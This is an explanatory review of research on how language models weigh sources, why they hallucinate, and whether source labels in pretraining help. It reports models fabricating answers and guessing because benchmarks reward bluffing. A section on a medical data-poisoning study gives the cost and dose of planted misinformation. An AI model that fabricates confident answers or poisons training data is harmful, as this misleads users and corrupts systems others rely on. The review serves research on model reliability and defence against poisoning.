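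Ashkinaze and colleagues distinguished what a model knows about sources from how it uses that knowledge. In their benchmark, Learn2Discern, a model first answers a question with a numerical answer, such as the share of Americans who held some opinion in 1973. The researchers then tell the model that a named news site gives a different figure, and the model can revise its answer. The claimed figure is the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They varied the site and the figure independently, over nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models.

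A model that took reliability into account would change its answer more for more reliable sources. For every model, the correlation between the size of the change and the site's expert rating was between 0.02 and 0.06, where 0 is the value expected by chance. Overall, the size of the change correlated slightly more with popularity (0.07) than with reliability (0.03).

The researchers then told the models to rate each source before revising. The correlation with expert ratings rose to 0.089, which is still very low, while the correlation with the models' own ratings was 0.46. The models therefore misjudged many sources and only partly followed their own ratings. Part of the shortfall comes from the experiment's design. In 48% of all trials, the models kept their original answer, often because it was already right, and those trials cannot show a preference between sources.

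Newer and larger models were better at resisting false claims, but not at weighing sources. When GPT-5's first answer was right, it kept that answer 92% of the time when presented with an incorrect claim, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5's correlation with source reliability was 0.032, lower than GPT-4o's 0.06. The improvement seems to come from judging the claim itself, which helps less when a model knows little about the subject.

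Models respond to broad types of source. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or organization. They measured how much attributing the tables to invented sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. None of the sources had a record of accuracy, so these preferences reflect general associations with types of source.

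Showing a social media user's table twice overturned the models' preferences. All 13 then favored it over the government's table, even though the second copy added no evidence. The average shift was about 30 percentage points. When one table named two users who agreed, which is a real majority, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still favored the government. The models were responding more to repeated text than to the number of independent sources.

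Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept most of the original preferences.

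Models can use a source's reliability well when the prompt states it as a track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a log of river forecasts by two villagers. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. When asked which villager to consult, the models chose the more accurate one at least 96% of the time. Five of the six also gave more credit to that villager's natural explanations of local events, such as a fever, but almost no extra credit to the villager's spiritual explanations. This fits the idea that reliability depends on the kind of claim, although Guan did not specify which explanations were true.

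Good sources don't guarantee accurate answers in newer models either. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked four models with web search 3,135 questions about politics and current events. Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best-rated sources, averaging 81.5 out of 100, but 41.1% of its answers contained at least one false claim. GPT-5.5's sources averaged 74.3, and only 8.9% of its answers contained a false claim.

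That comparison warrants caution. The source score depends only on the type of source and whether a state controls it. The automated fact-checker ran partly on GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, and the human fact-checkers agreed with each other only moderately. A false claim may also come from misreading a good source. Still, the results show that a high score for cited sources is a poor substitute for checking the answers.

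Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that part of the problem begins in pretraining, where models without source labels have to distinguish sources mainly by style. The poorer results on real news articles fit this explanation. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models trained with web addresses might learn to handle sources better. But the models they tested could already identify the more trustworthy source when asked, so to help, labels would have to change how a model uses this ability when it writes an answer.

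## Which factual errors could come from bad sources

Unreliable sources directly cause only some of the false statements language models make. A model may repeat a myth that is common on the web, and better sources or source labels might prevent this. But models also make up answers when they never learned the relevant fact, and they would do this even if every sentence in their pretraining corpus were true. Current factuality benchmarks mostly measure made-up answers, so source labels could work as intended and still barely change the scores.

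### Four kinds of error

An imitative falsehood is a false statement that a model makes because the falsehood is common in its training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, answering that you may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot.

Source labels are most likely to help with errors like this. Of the forty pages about blood in the veins, thirty have "blue" and ten have "red". If the thirty all carry a forum label and the ten a textbook label, the training loss is lowest when the model predicts "blue" after the forum label and "red" after the textbook label. Something must still make the model favor the textbook's answer when a user's question has no label. Labels also help little with a myth that newspapers and official sites repeat.

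A fabrication is a false statement that a model makes up because it never learned the fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, and all three were wrong. The differences suggest that the models were guessing rather than repeating an error from the web.

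Source labels can't supply a fact that is missing from the training data. They might reduce fabrication indirectly, for instance by helping a model learn rare facts from fewer examples. But they could also increase it. Academic text is full of exact titles and dates, so an academic label might make a model more likely to produce ones it hasn't learned.

An outdated fact was true when someone wrote it. A model whose corpus ends in 2023 may say that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister, although he left office in July 2024. The source of such an error can be reliable, so naming the publisher doesn't help. A date might help if the corpus contains both older and newer pages. Some news sites put the date in the web address, and the stability tag in *KoCo* separates temporary facts from lasting ones, but neither helps with events after the corpus ends.

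A model is unfaithful to a supplied text when it contradicts or adds to a document in its prompt. For example, it might summarize a report on a $4 million budget and write $40 million. The prompt contains the right figure, so the sources of the model's pretraining text have little to do with the mistake.

The cause of a single wrong answer is often unclear. A false birthday could come from an inaccurate web page or from a guess. Other errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, come from poor reasoning instead.

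### Why true text still leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues assume a corpus without a single error and prove that a base model which fits it well will still produce some. Their proof relates writing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the corpus with an equal number of plausible false ones, chosen at random. One can use the model as a classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. With |V| for the number of true ones, the result is

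share of false output ≥ 2 × (share of the test that the classifier gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

A model that can't tell true statements from false ones must therefore also write false ones, unless one of the last two terms is large. The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more possible false statements than true ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements really occur.

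Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave these statements too much probability overall, scaling their probabilities down would lower the training loss. If it gave them too little, scaling the probabilities up would lower the loss. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the base model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning.

The classifier can't identify the correct birthday of a person who is missing from the corpus. Birthdays follow no pattern, so ten thousand examples don't help predict another. Only one of 365 dates is right, and nothing in the corpus indicates which.

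Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model faces such cases. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose a corpus has 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. This singleton rate of 20% suggests that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. A calibrated model has to produce such statements about as often as people do, and nearly all of the model's will be false.

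Writing s for the singleton rate and N for the number of training examples, the bound for birthdays is

share of false output ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

which holds with at least 99% probability. In the example, the second and third terms subtract about two percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that would be wrong only about 20% of the time, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

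This result depends on calibration. A model that only repeated birthdays from its corpus would never be wrong, but it would be badly calibrated, because it would give all its probability to people who account for only 80% of birthday statements. A model that always answered "I don't know" would also avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, except in base models. They note that models rarely get famous birthdays such as Einstein's wrong, because the corpus repeats them.

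Kalai and colleagues discuss false statements in the corpus separately and much more briefly. Under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", they say that base models may copy errors from their data, so models trained on real corpora should make more errors than the bound, but they offer no theorem about how many more. They add that post-training reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Source labels would thus mainly affect the errors above the bound, some of which post-training already reduces.

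### Why models keep guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, so on average it will score higher than a model that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that developers who optimize for such scores train their models to bluff.

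"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. The paper argues from incentives and does not test whether a model trained under these rules would guess less.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models can avoid errors by declining to answer without also withholding many correct answers. A model that is 60% confident in every answer, and right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model started with 25% of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.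 The simulated model's ability to separate right from wrong answers was at the low end of what they found in published studies, but even at the high end, about 28% of correct answers were withheld. They recommend that models give uncertain answers with a hedge that honestly reflects their uncertainty.

Penalties and hedging would do little about a myth that appears a thousand times in a model's training data, because the model is likely to have high confidence in it. If developers succeed in discouraging guesses, bad sources could therefore account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

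Models also make errors when their sources are good and they know the facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a biography that roughly fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Models that chose the wrong scientist could often state the deciding fact correctly when asked about it alone.

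Hu and colleagues attribute factual errors to associations that are frequent in pretraining text. Given a prompt about a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, a model might still choose Einstein over Fermi because so much text connects Einstein with relativity. All of that text can be true and come from textbooks, so labeling its source would not remove the association. Their mathematical account is less convincing than their test results because it assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change which association the model favors.

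### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a benchmark for imitative falsehoods, has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracies. Some people would answer each question wrongly because of a false belief. Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They used this experience to write another 380 without testing them.

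An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether answers were informative. Their best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same measures.

The benchmark can also be scored more cheaply. One method uses GPT-judge, a smaller GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues trained to predict human verdicts, which it did with 90% to 96% accuracy. In the multiple-choice versions, the tested model writes nothing and is scored on the probabilities it gives to listed answers. MC1 is the share of questions on which the one correct option gets the highest probability. MC2 is the share of probability given to true options, averaged across questions. Scores from different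 versions can't be compared.

Larger models tested in 2021 gave less truthful answers. The largest model in the open GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues then changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. This suggests that larger models did worse on the original questions because they had learned the myths better, not because the form of the questions confused them.

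That pattern is now mainly of historical interest. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among the benchmarks that modern models have saturated. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer training data may contain them.

Another weakness is that a weak model can look truthful by saying little, as the mirror example shows. This matters for the small models that researchers train to test source labels. The answer key is also imperfect, or at least debatable. An outside checker disagreed with it on 7 of 100 sampled questions, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these were the checker's mistakes.

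Some of the questions are not about unreliable sources. GPT-3 generated the claim that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. A reputable publisher may well have printed the stories, so labeling the content type would help more than labeling the source's reliability.

### Galactica, a model trained on science

Meta trained Galactica mostly on scientific text instead of web text. Its corpus contained 106 billion tokens, of which 83% came from papers and only 1% from filtered Common Crawl pages (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). Meta released a public demo in November 2022 and withdrew it within days, after users showed that the model still invented convincing scientific content.

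The episode shows that a corpus of mostly good sources doesn't prevent fabrication. The argument of Kalai and colleagues would lead us to expect this, because scientific literature is full of details that appear only once or twice. Galactica also had a special marker for references, after which it predicted a citation to fit the preceding text, and it could do this even if no suitable paper existed.

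Galactica's failed demo doesn't show that source quality is irrelevant. The demo produced striking examples but no error rate, and there was no matching model trained on ordinary web text to compare it with. Galactica's developers also did not recommend it for general knowledge, which many users of a public demo will ask about.

Taylor and colleagues measured imitative falsehoods using the MC1 version of TruthfulQA. Their largest model scored 26%, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM, two larger models trained on more general text. All of these scores are low, since questions typically have four or five options and guessing would score a little over 20%. They conclude that data alone doesn't explain why language models struggle with the benchmark.

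Galactica's scores rose with size, from 19% for the three smallest versions to 24% and then 26% for the two largest. This is the opposite of the 2021 pattern, as one would expect if scientific text contains fewer myths to learn. But the comparison is loose because the models differ in more than their sources. Galactica's training also included example tasks, and Taylor and colleagues did not isolate their effect. The comparison also tests replacing poor sources, which is a stronger step than labeling them.

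### Benchmarks for made-up facts and citations

SimpleQA Verified consists of 1,000 questions about obscure facts, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Haas and colleagues selected them from the 4,326 in OpenAI's SimpleQA, which had wrong answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also dropped 809 questions because publishers of the reference pages restricted AI companies' use of their content.

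The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in September 2025 with 55.6. Claude Opus 4 was nearly as accurate on the questions it attempted, at 54.1% against 55.9%, but it attempted only about a third of them and scored 28.3. Models with web search answer almost every question correctly, so the benchmark is useful only for testing a model's recall without search.

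Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used 6,000 specialist questions on 42 topics, from law to software. They told models to answer only when confident. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unanswered questions, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

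Scores have since risen sharply. Claude Fable 5.2 now ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, with a net score of 67 and 79% of answers correct. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers are wrong, so its hallucination rate is still more than half. This fits the view of Yona and colleagues that models have improved mostly by learning more facts.

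Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so models can learn to hold back wrong guesses. But the rate doesn't show how many correct answers they also hold back. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, probably because it declines most questions.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations. The conversations started from 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and another model wrote the follow-up questions. Outside coding, models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge looked up the sources, including full papers, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, although this check covered only ten responses about research.

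Claude Opus 4.5 did best in February 2026, hallucinating about 30% of its claims with web search and 60% without it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search. Many of the remaining errors were claims that went beyond a real source. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

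Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of support, and they explicitly set aside stale or skewed training data as a different problem. A claim that accurately repeats an unreliable page can therefore pass. Of the four benchmarks, only TruthfulQA aims directly at errors that unreliable sources cause:

| Benchmark | Main kind of error | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Imitative falsehood | 58% truthful (GPT-3, 2021), since saturated |
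| SimpleQA Verified | Fabrication about obscure facts | Score of 55.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, September 2025) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Fabrication about specialist facts | Net score of 67 (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |
| HalluHard | Fabrication, and claims that cited sources don't support | About 30% hallucinated (Claude Opus 4.5 with search, February 2026) |

These tests mostly leave out facts that go out of date, because benchmark builders want answers that stay correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explicitly limits its test of remembered facts to facts that don't change or questions that give a date, such as who was US president in 1995. A model that confuses old and new information can therefore still score well, and a date label that fixed this confusion might not raise its score.

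## How a model comes to repeat what unreliable sources say

The third premise is that models absorb the errors in their pretraining text and repeat them. Experiments confirm that this can happen. How often it happens depends on the number of bad pages, which source the question resembles, and whether the bad pages all make the same mistake.

### Adding up the sources

Let x be the text so far, such as a question about veins, and let y be a possible answer. Among the pages in the corpus that contain x, a fraction P(s | x) come from source type s. On those pages, y comes next with probability P(y | x, s). Multiplying the two gives the fraction of matching pages that come from s and continue with y. The model doesn't see s, so the overall frequency of y is the sum over all sources:

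P(y | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) × P(y | x, s)

A model that fits the corpus perfectly gives y this probability. The formula describes the corpus and does not depend on how the model works internally.

Suppose that 70% of the pages matching a question are community pages, and half of those are wrong. Another 20% are media pages, of which 20% are wrong, and the last 10% are academic pages, of which 5% are wrong. If all the wrong pages give the same false answer, its probability is

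0.70 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.395

The model therefore gives the false answer 39.5% of the time, and community pages account for 35 of those 39.5 points. If the context shows that the text is academic, only the academic pages count, and the figure drops to 5%.

Most questions fall somewhere in between. By Bayes' rule, P(s | x) is proportional to the source's share of the corpus multiplied by how often that source uses the wording in x. Suppose the question contains a technical phrase that appears on 1% of the matching community pages, 2% of the media pages and 20% of the academic ones. Suppose too that pages with the phrase are wrong as often as others from the same source. Academic pages then make up 65% of the matches instead of 10%, and this shift alone lowers the chance of a false answer to 17%.

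These percentages apply when a program samples answers at random according to the model's probabilities. Many programs instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. For short answers, this usually produces the most probable answer, so it avoids errors made by a minority of pages but consistently repeats those made by a majority. In the example, the true answer has a probability of 60.5%, so greedy decoding would always give it. But for the forty pages about veins, where thirty have "blue", it would answer "blue" every time instead of three times in four.

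### What the formula implies for labels

If the wording already makes P(academic | x) close to 1, an academic label adds almost nothing.

Models infer sources from text, at least in simple cases. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small neural network trained on an artificial encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author with different beliefs. Each article had one author and no label giving the author's type. The encyclopedia contradicted itself, but the articles the network generated mostly did not mix up the authors. Of these articles, 31% were consistent with the first type, 33% with the second, and the remaining 36% only with the third. A simple classifier could also identify the type of author from the network's internal activations.

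The formula also implies that training with source labels need not change the answer to a question asked without one. Labeled documents teach the model what each source would write, P(y | x, s). Without a label in the prompt, the best prediction is still the sum over sources, so the false answer still has a probability of 39.5%. A cooldown on unlabeled documents pushes the model toward the same figure, because it minimizes the loss in that stage. Conditional inference, which puts an academic label before the question, would lower that probability to 5%.

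Labels can improve answers to questions that don't name a source only if they have an effect that the formula leaves out. They might help a model of limited size learn facts more accurately, or teach it to give more weight to some text. Post-training might also teach the model to answer in line with its better sources, which is easier if it has learned to distinguish them from the rest.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

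Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that models group sources. No publisher is right about everything, but truthful ones may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could represent these shared features as a "persona", infer from a prompt whether a truthful or an untruthful persona is writing, and continue the text as that persona would. Joshi and colleagues consider only falsehoods that the pretraining text supports, not fabrications.

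Researchers first tested whether a model's activations reveal in advance that an answer will be false. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and recorded its activations as it processed each question. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from these activations alone whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%, better than guessing. The score rose as the model processed more of the question, and using activations from the end of the answer improved it only slightly. However, the classifier may be detecting false assumptions in the questions rather than the type of writer the model has inferred.

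In a second experiment, they trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%. They also trained versions on false answers and on two sets of ordinary questions, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. The last column covers a separate set of 83 questions about common misconceptions.

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
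|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The training questions were factually unrelated to the test questions, so they could not have supplied the answers. The model must already have been able to give many of the true answers, and the training made it more likely to do so. Training on ordinary questions didn't have this effect.

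Some of the improvement may be specific to TruthfulQA, where many questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often right. On the other misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness by only five points, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers generalized to these misconceptions much better.

In the third experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on equations in an invented arithmetic, written by seven "agents". Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with its agent's name. For four of the agents, they left out all equations with one of the operators.

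When some of the other agents were truthful about every operator, the model gave true answers for a mostly truthful agent on the operator it had never seen that agent use, and false answers for an untruthful agent. When the other agents were each right about different operators, the model showed no clear pattern and tended to give false answers even for the most truthful agent.

The agents' names worked like source labels, so the experiment also bears directly on the fourth premise. It suggests that a model can distinguish labeled sources, but that it applies what it learns about a source's reliability to new subjects only if reliable sources tend to be reliable across subjects. Forums that are right about programming and wrong about medicine more closely resemble the second setup.

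The model had also computed both answers. Linear classifiers could recover the true result from its activations just before it answered 92% to 100% of the time, and the false one 79% to 96% of the time. They recovered the results of unrelated operations 24% to 48% of the time. The model had therefore kept the true meaning despite the false equations, and it seems to have selected one of the two answers. If large models work the same way, much of the problem is in how they select an answer, which a label in the prompt could affect. But the experiment made both answers equally easy to compute, which may not be true of facts and myths on the web.

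### Small amounts of medical misinformation

In a 2025 Nature Medicine article, Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University reported deliberately adding false text to a pretraining corpus. AHRQ, a US health research agency, describes the study as a simulated attack in its summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile, the corpus they used, contained more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write plausible false articles and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered versions produced more misinformation about the targeted topics.

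The best-known result involves less misinformation. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the researchers as saying that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. Generating the 2,000 articles they used cost five dollars. Tangermann's headline describes the whole model as compromised, which overstates a change of this size. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers were incorrect with the same amount of misinformation, but that figure means little without the error rate of a model trained on the original corpus.

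The dose is also larger than its share of the whole corpus suggests, because the mixture formula depends on a source's share of the pages that match the question. The 60 topics had about 230,000 references each on average, so 2,000 false articles about an average topic would add nearly 1% to the text about it.

There is some confusion about which models the researchers altered. Outside researchers can't change what finished models like GPT-4 and Llama 2 were trained on, but the medical center NYU Langone describes its researchers as injecting misinformation into both. The passage about Llama 2 that TechSpot quotes is an estimate that a similar attack on that model's training data would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

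The altered models did about as well as the controls on five medical benchmarks, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the harmful answers. The models had apparently learned false claims that the benchmarks don't test. TechSpot also reports that the altered models produced more harmful content on medical subjects the false articles did not cover. Memorizing individual claims can't explain this, but personas could, if the articles made the models more likely to write as an untruthful medical writer in general. The study did not test this.

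Prompting and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. This is a reason to doubt that post-training reliably corrects what a base model learned from bad text, although commercial post-training is much more extensive than the tuning tested.

The study is strong evidence that pretraining can teach falsehoods, but weaker evidence of how many falsehoods models learn from ordinary web pages. The researchers chose the subjects and made the articles entirely false, whereas real forum threads often contain replies that correct a false claim, and even a poor health site gets some facts right. The researchers warn about misinformation already online, but an experiment with planted articles can't measure its effect.

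### Training on social media posts

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses text from real people, but the outcome is different. Xing and colleagues further trained four small models, which had already completed pretraining and instruction tuning, on posts from Twitter, now X. They then gave every model the same brief instruction tuning.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. In the first, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. In the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality. It was told to label conspiracy theories, unsupported claims and misinformation as junk, but also clickbait and boasts about expensive vacations. Its labels matched those of human judges on 76% of posts. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens.

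The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The first test has grade-school science questions, which the model answers after writing out its reasoning. The second tests whether the model can find and combine information in a long text. The third measures compliance with harmful requests, so higher scores are worse.

| Test | No posts | Long posts with no engagement | Short, popular posts | Higher-quality posts | Low-quality posts |
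|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Harmful compliance | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

Short, popular posts did the most damage, although Xing and colleagues selected them without considering their content. The low-quality posts, which are more like unreliable sources, did less damage. The science score was back to 77.6 when a fifth of the training posts were higher-quality.

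The models mainly lost ability. In every condition, more than 70% of the wrong answers to the science questions came with no reasoning, and the share rose to 84% after training on short, popular posts. That increase is a plausible effect of text that seldom explains anything. Xing and colleagues did not test whether the models repeated claims from the posts, so the experiment provides little evidence about learned falsehoods.

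Post length explains only part of the drop in the science score. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the score was still 16.6 points lower after training on popular posts than after training on posts with no engagement. It is unclear why popularity matters. Even after further training on 50,000 instruction examples, the model remained 17.3 points below its original science score.

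The experiment also differs from ordinary pretraining, which mixes posts with trillions of other tokens. The last stage of these models' training consisted of three passes over posts alone. No other group appears to have published a replication. Until one does, the exact scores are less informative than the finding that text can make a model worse without teaching it anything false.

### When frequency favors the truth

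In the worked example, all the wrong pages gave the same answer. But a factual question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones, so independent mistakes should differ from one another. If the 39.5% probability of a false answer were split evenly among ten alternatives, each would have a probability of about 4%, far below the true answer's 60.5%. By this argument, a model could learn the true answer even from a corpus where most pages are wrong.

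Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the effect of unreliable sources on GPT-2, using a large set of facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated source got a random part of the facts right and replaced the rest with random errors. With 100 sources that were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. When they sampled from its full distribution instead, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source.

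*Transcendence* (2024) proves that, in a simple case, a model can outperform the single expert whose output it was trained on. If the expert mixes correct answers with random noise, the model does better once sampling favors the most probable answers strongly enough. Abreu and colleagues cite a chess example from the same work, in which a model trained on games by players rated 1000 reached a rating of 1500.

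Non-experts often share misconceptions, however, and a majority vote then gives the wrong answer. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than its sources if those sources write mostly about what they know. For two sources a and b, a model that reproduces their mixture can outperform both only if the average over questions of

(accuracy of a − accuracy of b) × (share of a − share of b)

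is positive, where the shares are the fractions of text on that question from each source. Roughly, the source that knows more about a subject must also write more about it. The worked example fails this test, because community pages are both the least accurate and the most common. A medical question could fail it if patients write far more than doctors, while a programming question could pass it on the same forum. Simulated sources that knew only 1% or 10% of the facts were enough for nearly perfect accuracy, provided that there were many of them and that they mostly kept to their own subjects.

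Training itself might favor the truth, even when true and false answers are equally frequent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would assign half its probability to the correct solution and half to all the wrong ones combined.

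When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, roughly what frequency alone would give. The same contrast appeared in a similar experiment with larger models, of up to about 3 billion parameters, where the correct solution got about 55% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with a consistent rule. The preference for the correct solution was therefore modest, and it mostly disappeared when the errors were consistent. One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem.

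Frequency mattered much more. When the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by consistently swapping names, for example changing every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in just under half of comparisons. These were small models, mostly trained on artificial mathematics, so the percentages won't apply to commercial models.

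Popular myths produce consistent errors. People who believe that blood in the veins is blue can all point to how veins look through skin, and many of them learned the claim from each other, so their pages are not independent evidence. Mistakes about an obscure person's birthday are more likely to differ from one another. The third premise is therefore most convincing for widely shared misconceptions and weakest for isolated mistakes.

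Frequency can produce falsehoods from text that is entirely true, as with Einstein and relativity. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) give the example of a corpus that mentions one brand's red shoes a thousand times as often as another brand's blue shoes. A model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. On PopQA, a question set that covers many rare facts, the base model Qwen3-4B gave the right answer first only 13% of the time, but the right answer was among its most probable candidates 32% of the time.

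## What putting the web address before each document does

Putting a page's web address before its text takes almost no extra resources. In most experiments, it made small language models slightly better at multiple-choice benchmarks and easier to steer. This supports the fourth premise, that source labels help a model tell sources apart. It is less clear whether the model also learns which sources to believe. Random strings worked as well as real addresses, and the benefit was small or absent when prompts were short.

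### From control codes to web addresses

The idea goes back to CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce. To control what the model writes, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) started every training sequence with a code naming its origin, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider under the Horror code and about a satisfied customer under the Reviews code.

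For one large collection of web pages, the training data also included each page's address. The model learned how the parts of an address relate to the text that follows, so a user could invent an address containing a subject and a date to get a matching article. The codes also work in reverse, letting the model estimate which part of its training data a given text most resembles.

A code can reproduce the style of a source without its accuracy. One sample that Keskar and colleagues generated with the Wikipedia code reads like an encyclopedia entry but claims that Pierre-Joseph Proudhon coined the term "anarchism" in an 1844 book called *The Poverty of Philosophy*. Karl Marx wrote that book in 1847 as an attack on Proudhon.

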